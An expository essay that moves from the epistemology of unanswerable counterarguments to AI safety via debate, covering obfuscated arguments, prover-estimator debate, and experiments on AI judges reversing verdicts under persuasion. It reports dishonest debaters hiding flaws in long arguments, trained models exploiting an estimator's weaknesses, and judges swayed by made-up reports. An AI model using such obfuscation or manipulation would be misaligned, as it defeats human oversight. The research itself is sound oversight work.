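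### Ballantyne's doubts and Simion's duty

Ballantyne agrees that people can dismiss some arguments they can't fault. A reader who can't find the mistake in a paper by scientists working for a tobacco company can still know that smoking causes cancer. But Ballantyne thinks the reader can dismiss the paper because they know what most experts believe and who paid for it, and that being an amateur is irrelevant.

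Fantl allows that a claim can sometimes be known to be false just because it seems obviously false. Ballantyne replies that an amateur's sense of what is obvious hasn't been trained on a representative sample of the facts, so it will be right only by luck. He also imagines an amateur who realizes that if she were an expert and found the argument flawless, she would have to become less confident. It seems strange to let her keep her confidence because she never did the work needed to evaluate the argument.

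Fantl answers that an expert would probably have found the flaw. This seems right, because an expert's failure to find a flaw is different evidence from an amateur's, and the amateur has only her own. Fantl agrees that if she learned that experts couldn't find one either, she might no longer know that her view is true. Ballantyne's other doubt is harder to answer. Fantl's advice is only for people who know that their view is true, and in a controversy people on both sides usually think they do, so Anna can't use the advice to find out whether she knows.

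In *Resistance to Evidence*, Mona Simion defends nearly the opposite view. She argues that people have a duty to form and revise beliefs in response to evidence that is easily available and undefeated, whereas philosophers have mostly asked when people are permitted to believe something. She counts a fact as evidence for a claim if you are in a position to know it and it makes the claim more probable for you. She considers failing to take in such facts a malfunction, like that of an organ that doesn't take in what it needs to do its job. Her main examples are people who deny climate change or distrust vaccines.

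Simion and Fantl disagree less than they may seem to. If an argument would convince Anna equally often whether it was right or wrong, being convinced by it gives her no evidence for its conclusion. If it would convince her 90% of the time when right and 60% of the time when wrong, being convinced does make the conclusion more probable, and ignoring this would be resisting evidence in Simion's sense. It is less clear whether an article that takes a weekend and a textbook to understand is easily available to her, but the news that the journal published it certainly is, because she has already heard it.

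### Two separate decisions

Anna has to decide whether to read the objection and whether its existence already counts against her view. People often treat these as the same question.

Vavova (2010), in *Rational Humility and Other Epistemic Killjoys*, uses an example to separate lowering your confidence from investigating further. You watch a video and study some data, which convince you that the polar ice caps are melting fast. Weeks later you get a letter saying that the video contained hidden cues that made half of the participants read the data in a particular way, and that the other half drew the opposite conclusion. Vavova thinks you should be less confident as soon as you read the letter, before you have looked into anything, even though you might be able to consult a climate scientist and become confident again. Going back over the data might not help, because if the cues affected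 you, you would find the data just as compelling the second time.

Anna should likewise drop from 80% to 67% when she hears of the objection, and she should stay there if she decides not to read it. Not having seen the argument doesn't justify going back to 80%, and neither does being a bad judge of actuarial work. Her poor judgment would be a reason to distrust her own reaction to the article, but the drop to 67% is based on the journal editors' decision to print it, which didn't depend on her judgment.

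Whether to change a belief because a counterargument exists is a separate decision from whether to examine the counterargument. The mathematician who heard about the gap in Mochizuki's proof had good reason to lower her confidence, but could have learned very little by reading papers she couldn't follow. If the journal criticizes every fund once a year, Anna shouldn't change her mind just because this year's piece appears, but she may still want to read it because it might contain a sum she can check.

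An argument can also be worth reading for reasons other than deciding whether it is right. *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind* (McCormick, 2024) argues against Fantl that engaging with people whose claims you know are false can be fruitful, even if you aren't open to changing your mind.

### Substitutes for reading

If Anna can't judge the article, she can look for someone who can. *Why You Should Never Update Your Beliefs*, a blog post with an ironic title, summarizes the philosopher Michael Huemer's argument for going straight to the experts. People who weigh the arguments on a public issue themselves may agree with the experts and have wasted their time, disagree and probably be wrong, or remain undecided. The exceptions are subjects on which the experts are biased or otherwise unreliable.

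Anna can calculate how much an expert's help is worth. If the accounts don't rule out her view, the independent actuary in the previous section has a 90% chance of telling her that the objection fails; if they do, the chance is 15%. She goes without insurance if he rejects the objection and buys some if he endorses it. Her average cost is then $6,825, so his verdict is worth $3,175 to her. Her own reading, with rates of 90% and 60%, was worth only $600, so she would do better to pay him $1,000 than to read the article herself for free.

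A computer can help check some arguments. If the objection depends on a long calculation, Anna can ask someone to rerun it from the published accounts. This would catch arithmetic mistakes, but not an unrealistic assumption about investment returns. If an argument is purely mathematical, a reader can look for a proof checked in Lean.

She can also wait for other people to reply. Alexander thinks that doctors are right to ignore exciting new studies until further studies and reviews test them, because so many medical findings turn out to be wrong. Waiting suits Anna if she doesn't have to decide yet and somebody is likely to examine the objection in the meantime. But the insurer may raise its price once the objection becomes widely known. While she waits, her credence should stay at 67%. If a year passes without a reply, she will need to find out whether anyone tried to write one, because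 every other member of the fund may have been waiting too.

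## What a judge should infer in a debate between AI systems

Anna could also ask an AI system about the journal's objection. But a capable model will write both a case against the fund and a case for it if she asks, and she may be unable to find a flaw in either. People who train AI systems have a similar problem. They often reward the answers that human raters prefer, but this stops working when the raters can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

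Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a method of supervision in which AI systems argue against each other before a less capable judge. In its simplest form, it has five steps:

1. Two AI systems see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks as winner the system that said "the most useful true thing".
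5. The training process rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

The model improves by debating itself, much as chess and Go programs improve by playing themselves. Because human time is scarce, a separate model can learn to predict the human verdicts and judge most of the debates. After training, people can use the model's answers without holding a debate.

Debate training makes a model honest only if honest arguments win. Irving and colleagues therefore assume that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting.

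### Objections and replies

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of someone asking where to go on vacation. One debater recommends Alaska and the other recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. The first debater points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who made up her mind after each statement would favor Bali, then Alaska, then Bali again. The debate should end only when one side thinks nothing more it could say would change her mind.

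A claim stands if every objection to it has a reply that survives further objection. Suppose two AI systems debate whether the judge should go on vacation to Alaska or Bali. Almost any destination has some drawback, so the judge learns little from hearing that Bali has one. She learns a great deal if the strongest available opponent of Alaska raises an objection that the strongest available defender can't answer.

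The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing everything relevant to the choice, and a debater who changes their answer halfway through, say to Hawaii, loses. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. The best first move depends on a vast number of possible games, but an amateur can still learn something about it by watching two strong players finish one game and counting the score.

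A single line of argument can settle a debate only if a debater can win by exposing one flaw, even when the opponent has made several other points. Irving and colleagues note that competitive debating differs because it penalizes people for leaving points unanswered. The one-flaw rule also causes trouble when many weak pieces of evidence add up to a strong case, because each piece is easy to attack. They suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it.

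Debaters also need to commit to an answer in advance. In a small experiment, Irving and colleagues trained a program to recognize handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. They then had an honest and a dishonest player take turns choosing the pixels. The program's accuracy rose to 74.4% if the dishonest player could keep changing which wrong digit it argued for, and to 88.9% if that player had to name one at the start. Glazer and Rubinstein's error-free debate depends on commitment in the same way.

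### What debate could settle in theory

Irving and colleagues also worked out which questions debate could answer if both sides played perfectly. They replaced the human judge with a program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

Such a judge can answer only fairly easy questions on its own. If an AI system proposes a solution, the judge can also handle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as a large sudoku. If a second system can then object, the judge can handle questions like "is there a proposal that survives every objection?" Each further turn adds another "is there a reply" or "for every objection" to the question. With a reasonable number of turns, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving them would take longer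 than the age of the universe.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose a debater states how many primes there are below 10^100, and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong. The opponent says which half, the first debater splits that half again, and so on. After about 330 rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. With some subtraction and that one test, the judge has settled a question about more primes than there are atoms in the observable universe.

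The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge makes no mistakes. In the example, the opponent has to know which half contains the error, and might have to count the primes itself to find out. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and don't expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### What a win tells the judge

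Suppose Anna judges a debate in which one AI system, the defender, has to argue that the pension fund is fine, and another, the critic, has to argue that it will fail. Both can always produce an argument, so the critic would have produced one whether or not the fund is fine. The existence of the critic's argument therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and Anna should stay at 80%.

The judge can learn more from who wins. Suppose the side with the true answer wins 75% of such debates. The critic then wins 75% of the time if the fund will fail and 25% of the time if it is fine, so a win for the critic has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the side with the true answer wins only 55% of the time, the ratio is 0.55 ÷ 0.45, or about 1.2.

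| How often the true side wins | Likelihood ratio if the critic wins | Anna's credence if the critic wins | Anna's credence if the defender wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 55% | 1.2 | 77% | 83% |
| 75% | 3 | 57% | 92% |
| 95% | 19 | 17% | 99% |

Anna is the judge, so the win rate is partly a fact about her. To estimate it, she would have to judge debates on questions whose answers she could look up afterward, and her record on those might not carry over to harder questions. (The next section covers how accurate judges have been in experiments.)

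The table also applies only if the true side wins equally often whichever side it is on. If critics persuade Anna at the same rates as the journal's article did in the previous section (90% when the fund will fail and 60% when it is fine), the true side wins 65% of debates on average. She needs to know both rates, because the average would suggest a ratio of almost 1.9 for a critic's win, when the actual ratio is 1.5.

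Holding more debates helps if their errors are independent. At a win rate of 55%, the critic would have to win six more debates than the defender to give Anna slightly more evidence than a single win at 75%. But if she falls for the same misleading point every time, the extra debates give her almost no new evidence.

A judge can learn more from the existence of an objection if the critic was free not to make it. Irving and colleagues stress that in the original proposal, no debater has to defend an assigned falsehood, and both may give the same answer. Suppose a well-trained system would dispute 90% of false answers and 20% of true ones. An objection is then 4.5 times as likely if the answer is false. If the system disputes the claim that the fund is fine, Anna's credence in the claim falls from 80% to 47% before she reads the argument. If it agrees, her credence rises to 97%. So before she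 reacts to an AI system's objection, she should find out whether somebody told it to object.

### Arguments with a hidden flaw

These figures assume that honest debaters can usually show what is wrong with a false argument. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that honest debaters often couldn't. They had people debate physics problems before judges who knew less physics, and changed the rules whenever dishonest debaters found a way to cheat. No rule change stopped dishonest debaters from building long arguments that both sides knew were wrong somewhere, although neither could say where. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

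Suppose a dishonest debater has to defend the false claim that the fund will fail. It picks a statement that both debaters consider about 50% likely, such as that the fund's members will live two years longer than the accounts assume. It then argues that they will live two years longer, and that if they do, the fund will fail. At least one of these steps must be wrong, but the honest opponent doesn't know which. The dishonest debater can defend each step with two smaller steps of the same kind. In Barnes and Christiano's formal version, exactly one step is false however often the debater repeats this, so after ten rounds there is one error among 1,024 steps. The troll who misled the mathematician also used "if" statements about things she was unsure of, but all of his were true.

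Suppose Anna is judging an argument with 100 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that they are all correct is 0.99^100, or 37%, so there is a 63% chance that at least one is wrong. An honest critic may be able to say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. If Anna checks one step, she will probably find that it is correct.

The critic's failure to name an error is stronger evidence that every step is right if the critic was likely to find any error that existed. If it would find an existing error 90% of the time, its failure to name one raises the chance that every step is right from 37% to 85%. If it would find one only 5% of the time, the chance rises to just 38%.

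Anna often won't know which case she is in. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest critic can claim there must be a mistake somewhere. In both cases, she sees a complicated argument, one debater who calls it sound, and another who doubts it without pointing to an error. Barnes and Christiano found no general way to tell the two cases apart.

If Anna accepts every argument in which nobody has found a flaw, a dishonest debater can win by making its arguments long enough to hide their flaws. Training would reward this, so such arguments would become more common. If she rejects every long argument that might contain a hidden flaw, a dishonest critic can defeat a correct engineering report or mathematical proof without finding an error. Honest systems would then learn to give only answers with short justifications, even when they knew better answers.

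The judge could check steps at random, but this works well only for some arguments. If one wrong step out of 100 is enough to ruin the argument, she has to check 90 steps for a 90% chance of finding it. If it would take at least ten wrong steps to make the conclusion false, she needs to check only 20 for about the same chance of finding one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could be trusted only for arguments that are short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few mistakes.

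They thought many important decisions don't have such arguments. An experienced physicist may be justifiably 90% sure of an answer because she has solved hundreds of similar problems, but unable to explain her reasons in steps a layperson could check. Debate is a poor way to convey this kind of knowledge.

One response is to require debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that humans could judge. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed debates of this kind that an honest side with limited computing power can always win. But for a complex question, writing out the whole argument may take too long.

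### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, described a way to avoid both the full write-out and the need to find the hidden flaw. Instead of finding the error, the honest critic only has to be reasonable about how likely each part of the argument is to contain one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the current version, in which an AI system called the prover makes the argument and another called the estimator assigns probabilities:

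1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim in question is true.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. The prover breaks the claim into a few subclaims that together would settle it.
4. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including the chance of each combination of true and false ones.
5. The rules compare the estimator's probability for the claim with the one its new probabilities imply. If they differ in the direction the prover named, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If they differ in the other direction, it loses.
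6. The prover chooses one subclaim, and both systems repeat the process from step 2.
7. After a fixed number of rounds, the remaining claim is simple enough for a human to judge, and the human's verdict replaces the estimator's new probabilities in step 5.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, and the stakes rise every round. The prover can also get a small reward at the start, and is more likely to get it the more closely its answer agrees with the estimator's first probability.

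Suppose the prover defends a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Nine are true and one is false, but neither system knows which. In the older form of debate, the critic had to guess which one was false, and would be right one time in ten. If the prover hid the error this way for three rounds, the critic would find it one time in a thousand.

In the new form, the estimator can say that exactly one subclaim is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. This is consistent with giving the original claim a probability of zero. The prover has to find a subclaim whose probability is wrong. If it picks one and says that 90% is too low, it will be right nine times out of ten, gaining 0.1 each time, and will lose 0.9 the other time. Its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so on average it gains nothing by hiding an error that it can't locate.

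### Which true claims it rejects

But a dishonest estimator could give the same probabilities even when all ten subclaims are true. It would be completely wrong about the original claim, but wrong by only 10 percentage points about each subclaim. Each time the prover divides a subclaim into ten more, the estimator can spread its error again, so it is off by 1 point in the second round and a tenth of a point in the third. When a human finally judges a claim, the estimator loses almost nothing.

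To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require honest arguments to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. This must hold however the errors are related. A lower ρ means a more stable argument.

For example, suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that a majority do. Critics would have to overturn ten of the 40 favorable studies, or a quarter of them, to remove the majority, so the argument has a stability of 4. An argument with ten steps that must all be right has a stability of 10, because a 10% chance of error in each step can be enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong.

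Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that in these debates, a prover that knows the answer to every subclaim and has a sufficiently stable argument can guarantee itself a minimum average reward by being honest, whatever the estimator does. They also proved that, whatever strategy the prover uses, some estimator with limited extra computing power can keep the prover's average reward close to or below a limit that falls as its answers become less accurate. This second result holds even if the prover uses unstable arguments with errors that nobody can find.

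So when the prover has only an unstable argument for a true claim, the method treats the claim as if it were false. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes pointed out that this rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct. She praised the technical work but didn't think it solved the examples in her original post. A judge could always avoid being fooled by rejecting anything suspicious, but her original problem was how to avoid being fooled without also rejecting good arguments.

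Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that a stable argument exists if there are enough independent pieces of evidence for a claim, but they leave open how often real questions have enough. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having the debaters write proofs that Lean can check and using debate for the rest. Their own proof shows why this might help, since the main theorem in the 2025 preprint defined stability incorrectly, an error that three other researchers later found and fixed.

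The guarantees are about training and don't cover how Anna should read a single debate. Under them, the prover does best, averaged over many questions, by answering correctly. If training succeeds, and the prover knows how to complete stable arguments for nearly all the questions, the theorem can guarantee, for example, that it answers more than 95% of them correctly. If its mistakes are equally common in both directions, its answer that the fund will fail would then have a likelihood ratio of at least 19. This evidence would come from how its developers trained it, so Anna wouldn't need to see an argument.

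That conclusion holds only if the estimator has access to roughly the same knowledge as the prover. In the discussion of the post, Irving said that a much stronger prover could make arguments the estimator couldn't handle, and he agreed that systematic errors by human judges are a serious problem. The prover also has to keep the number of subclaims in each round small, because the computation the estimator needs grows exponentially with that number.

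Ordinary training may also fail to find the honest strategies. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model as prover and estimator on reading-comprehension questions. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information, rather than honest strategies. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives and what training can learn, but their models were tiny by current standards. They also trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities, instead of making it lose whatever the prover gained. The result is a reason to test the method on stronger models before relying on it, but it is only weak evidence that the method would fail on them.

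### How much the judge has to check

Even if honest debaters win, a human judge has to read enough of the debate to see that they have won. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates the minimum number of bits, or yes-or-no pieces of information, that the judge must look at. It finds that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, this number grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length.

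The method is a form of cross-examination. One debater writes out a whole computation, the other points to a single step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. For a computation with about a million steps, the judge needs to read only 23 bits, 20 to identify the step and three for its result and the two values it used.

As in the 2018 result, the debaters have unlimited computing power. A critic can find a mistake in a million written steps by repeating the computation, but for the hardest problems it may need abilities that no real system has. The judge therefore has very little work to do, but the obfuscated arguments problem remains.

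*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) returns to debaters with limited computing power and gives the critic a new move. The first debater breaks its claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the critic then shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, the first debater loses at once. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters, and the debate continues with that subclaim until a human can judge it.

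Suppose the first debater says that two-thirds of the papers on a subject support its claim, and that the claim is true if a majority do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers cited as support must not support it, so a critic who checks one at random has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a bad one. If the first debater instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, the critic can win by pointing out that one bad paper would overturn it and that finding that paper might require checking all 50.

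The critic only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not which of them are false. Li and colleagues proved that a debater who gives a wrong answer loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds and ρ is the stability measure from before. With a stability of 4 and three rounds, that is at least one debate in 64. An honest debater with a stable argument never loses, provided the human judge is always right.

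A single loss would prove that the first debater had answered wrongly or lacked a stable argument, but a single win would be weak evidence of honesty, because a dishonest debater could win 63 times out of 64. A dishonest debater would have only about a 5% chance of winning 190 debates in a row, so an honest one would be about 20 times as likely to achieve that record. By comparison, if each round had 99 subclaims, a judge would have to check about 970,000 to cover every subclaim at the lowest level.

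These figures are sensitive to human error. If the judge wrongly decides 1% of the final subclaims, an honest debater will lose 1% of its debates, while a dishonest one might lose only about 2.5%. A single loss would then have a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 instead of being conclusive. Anna should therefore look at how often a debater loses over many debates, and have several people judge any subclaim that decides a debate.

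This method improves on prover-estimator debate because its guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, and because honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. But it accepts the same kinds of argument. Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do substantially better with such arguments if it treats human judgment as a black box, which people can consult but can't look inside. To verify long arguments that depend on every step, researchers would have to drop this assumption or find some other structure to exploit.

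If an argument is robust enough, the judge may not need a second AI system. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that developers can count on having two equally able systems, at least one of them truthful. They designed methods in which a single system proves that its conclusion follows from a large number of human judgments or database entries, and the judge checks a few of these at random. Suppose the conclusion would still hold if any 5% of the entries were wrong. If the conclusion is false, more than 5% must be wrong, and 59 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, whether there are a thousand entries or a million.

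Anna can try a rough version of this with one AI system. She can ask it to list the evidence for its verdict on the fund and to say how many items could be wrong before the verdict changed. If the answer is a quarter of them, she can look up a dozen at random, which gives her about a 97% chance of finding a mistake if that many are wrong. If the answer is one, she won't learn much from a dozen checks and should ask for a different argument.

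## Testing whether judges respond correctly to counterarguments

Suppose an AI system tells Anna that the pension fund is fine. She shows it the journal's objection, and it changes its answer. How much she should now doubt the first answer depends on how often the system abandons wrong answers, and how often right ones, when someone argues against them. Say Anna was 80% sure of the first answer. If the system abandons 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, the change is evidence against the first answer with a likelihood ratio of 3, and her confidence in it should drop to 57%. If it abandons 60% of both, the change isn't evidence either way, and her confidence should stay at 80%.

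Researchers have run many experiments on how AI judges react to arguments, but several of the best known measure only one of these rates.

### What a good test needs

A test should include arguments against both right and wrong answers. Otherwise, a judge can get a perfect score by ignoring every argument when researchers attack only right answers, or by always giving in when they attack only wrong ones.

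A test also needs a control that contains no real argument. A model judge may change its answer just because someone asked again or because the prompt got longer. Researchers can check for this by repeating the question in neutral words, or by showing the judge text that looks like an argument but says nothing about the question. The control also helps show whether the judge reacts to an argument's content or only to its existence.

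Researchers should measure a judge's tendency to accept answers separately from its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, because a judge can catch more wrong answers by rejecting more answers overall, without getting better at spotting the wrong ones.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates these two possibilities. It assumes that each answer looks more or less right to the judge, and that the judge accepts any answer that looks right enough. Wrong answers look less right on average, but the two groups overlap. If each group follows a bell curve with the same spread, two numbers describe the judge:

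d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

c = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)]

Here z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The first number, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two curves and measures how well the judge discriminates. The second, c, is the criterion and measures how right an answer has to look before the judge accepts it, so a lower c means a more lenient judge.

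These invented judges show how the numbers work. The last two columns give likelihood ratios, which are what Anna needs.

| Judge | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c | A rejection favors "wrong" by | An acceptance favors "right" by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | 5.3 to 1 | 5.3 to 1 |
| More lenient | 50% | 2.3% | 2 | −1 | 22 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
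| Less able | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 | 2.2 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |

The lenient judge tells answers apart as well as the original judge does, but Anna should give more weight to its rejections and less to its acceptances. She should give less weight to both kinds of verdict from the less able judge.

### Arguments against right answers

In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 2,052 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. They told a model to write an argument of one to ten sentences for a wrong option, then asked the model the question in a fresh session. If it answered correctly, they showed it the argument, saying only that this reasoning supported another choice, and asked again.

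The flip rate is the share of initially correct answers that a model abandons after being shown a counterargument. It ranged from 17.5% for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. For GPT-5.1 it was 23.4%. The mean flip rate stayed between 47% and 50% whether the argument had one sentence or ten, though two of the smaller Qwen models flipped about 10 percentage points more often when the arguments were longest.

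Models abandoned 21% of their correct answers in elementary mathematics and 81% in moral disputes. Some of the changed answers in moral disputes may not be mistakes, because the "correct" answer to a moral question may be open to reasonable doubt, whereas a model can recheck a sum.

Which model was challenged explained 77% of the variation in flip rates, and which model wrote the argument explained only 12%. Still, when Nikeghbal and colleagues selected the argument that had flipped the most models on each question, the average flip rate rose from 50% to 62%, and one model's rate rose by almost 24 points. A test with typical arguments can therefore underestimate how often a judge will flip when an opponent tries many arguments and keeps the best.

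The researchers measured the flip rates with the models' reasoning modes turned off, so the rates may not apply when models reason at length before answering, as many people would now have them do. They also challenged only right answers, so they did not measure how often a challenge leads a model to correct a wrong one.

Anna can still use the results to get an upper limit on a flip's likelihood ratio by treating the flip rate as a false-alarm rate. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio is at most 1 ÷ 0.973, or 1.03, so she can ignore its flips on questions like these. For Qwen3.5-35B, the ratio could be as high as 5.7, but if the model abandons its wrong answers just as rarely, 17.5% of the time, the ratio is 1.

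### Plausible explanations and lenient judges

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 judges, all AI models that can process images, on both right and wrong answers. Each judge saw a picture, such as a chart or a medical scan, with a question and a proposed answer, and had to accept or reject the answer. The researchers changed only the explanation that came with the answer. On the main set of 180 questions, the averages were as follows.

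| Explanation shown | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

When judges saw explanations, their rejection rate fell by about 13 points for wrong answers and about 11 points for right ones. They became more lenient (the signal-detection criterion fell by about 0.4) but not clearly better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′ did not clearly change). Overall accuracy alone would not have revealed this change. It fell by less than two points because the extra right answers the judges accepted offset most of the extra wrong ones.

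The persuasive arguments used 41 different techniques, but on average they worked no better than a plain justification. Explanations also affected judges on a set of easy questions. The judges answered 93% of these correctly when asked directly, but persuasive arguments reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

These explanations supported the proposed answer, so they were not counterarguments in the usual sense, although an explanation supporting a wrong answer does oppose a judge that would otherwise have rejected that answer. The judge also saw the explanation before giving a verdict, and models may react differently when someone challenges an answer they have already given.

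The controls help show what the judges were reacting to. Empty explanations, which had the right form but no content specific to the question, raised the criterion by 0.08, a small shift toward rejection. If the mere existence of an explanation had made the judges lenient, the empty ones should have lowered the criterion. Explanations taken from a different question raised the criterion by 0.95, so the judges evidently noticed whether an explanation was relevant. They became lenient only when the content supported the answer they were judging.

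But judges can react to content without evaluating it well. A relevant explanation made them more willing to accept an answer whether or not the picture supported it.

Results varied widely between judges. When shown explanations, the eight open-source models rejected wrong answers about 20 points less often, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected them slightly more often. Luna also rejected fewer right answers, so the explanations helped it on this set, although it showed the usual weakness on another. Telling judges to be conservative helped on average, but the effect on how often they rejected wrong answers ranged from a 23-point gain to a one-point loss. A developer would therefore have to test the instruction on the particular judge.

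### Who the challenges are aimed at

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, show how much the design of a test can affect its result. They had two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, choose the better response to a prompt from each of 100 pairs. They then challenged the verdicts by merely expressing doubt, by saying that experts disagreed, or by giving reasons for preferring one response.

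When the challenge always opposed the first verdict, the judges reversed 49% of their verdicts. They reversed 74% when the challenge cited experts, and their agreement with human preferences fell from 67% to 48%. Repeating the original question changed only 2 of 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none.

Dutta and Moharir then balanced the targets, choosing which response each challenge would favor regardless of the judge's first verdict. The judges now changed only 19% of their verdicts. Even when the challenges cited experts, the judges' agreement with human preferences fell only from 63.7% to 60.5%.

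The drop was smaller partly because about half of the balanced challenges supported the judge's first verdict. But the judges' final verdicts also favored the response supported by the challenge slightly less often than after a neutral request, which implies that about half of the changes were away from that response. The judges seem to have reacted to the existence of a challenge rather than its content, treating almost any challenge as a sign that their first verdict was wrong, even if the challenge agreed with it.

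The first version of the test also shows why counting harmful changes can be misleading. The judges reversed 54% of their wrong verdicts and only 45% of their right ones. Yet 64% of the reversals that the researchers could compare with human preferences were for the worse, because 68% of the first verdicts had been right. A reversal had a likelihood ratio of 0.54 ÷ 0.45 = 1.2, which is very weak evidence that the first verdict was wrong.

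The same caution applies to *Jagged Judges* (2026), a Meta study of nine models on 14 judging tasks, such as deciding whether a text is toxic or whether an AI system wrote it. The models changed 25% to 71% of their verdicts under up to ten rounds of scripted challenges, and 62% to 91% when another AI system adapted its arguments to the conversation. Repetition and trivial changes to the prompt altered only 2% to 9% of verdicts, so the challenges clearly had an effect. Where the correct label was known, 56% to 63% of the changes under scripted challenges were away from the correct label, as were 70% of those under adaptive persuasion.

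The Meta researchers conclude that pressure nearly always makes judges less accurate. This is a good reason not to let outsiders argue with a judge after it has decided, but it doesn't show that judges can't tell good challenges from bad ones. If 60% of the first verdicts were right, and judges abandoned right and wrong verdicts at the same rate, 60% of the changes would be from right to wrong. The researchers also deliberately picked difficult cases, and a weaker argument can change a close decision. The verdicts that changed most often were those on which the nine models had disagreed before anyone challenged them.

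### Reports without arguments

In both studies, some challenges reported disagreement without giving an argument, and these often swayed judges more than arguments did. In Dutta and Moharir's tests, citing experts changed more verdicts than giving reasons did. On the yes-or-no tasks in *Jagged Judges*, a counterargument changed 19% of verdicts in the first round, while a made-up report that three independent reviewers disagreed changed 32%.

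This isn't necessarily irrational. If three independent reviewers really had disagreed, a judge should have become less confident, just as Anna did when she heard that an actuarial journal had published an objection. The judges had no way to know that the reviewers were fictional. But the experimenters made the same claim whether the verdict was right or wrong, so its true likelihood ratio was 1, and any judge that believed it would tend to lose accuracy.

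A fairer test would use two sources, one that reports disagreement mostly when the verdict is wrong and one that reports it every time. After seeing both track records, a good judge would change its verdicts more often in response to the first source and ignore the second. Without this comparison, a judge can score well by dismissing reports it should have believed.

### Early experiments on debate

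In the experiments so far, a judge heard an argument for only one side at a time. AI debate is meant to improve on this by letting an opponent reply. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. The judges had to choose between two answers without reading the story. The debaters could read it, and a tool checked whether their quotations were genuine.

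For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser assigned to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, a setup called consultancy.

| Help the judge received | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

If the judges' errors were spread evenly, a human verdict would favor the chosen answer by about 7 to 1 after a debate and 3.5 to 1 after hearing one adviser. Khan and colleagues also made the AI systems more persuasive, for instance by having them write several arguments and keep the one a model rated most convincing. This made judges less accurate when they heard a single adviser but more accurate when they heard a debate, because the debater with the right answer benefited more.

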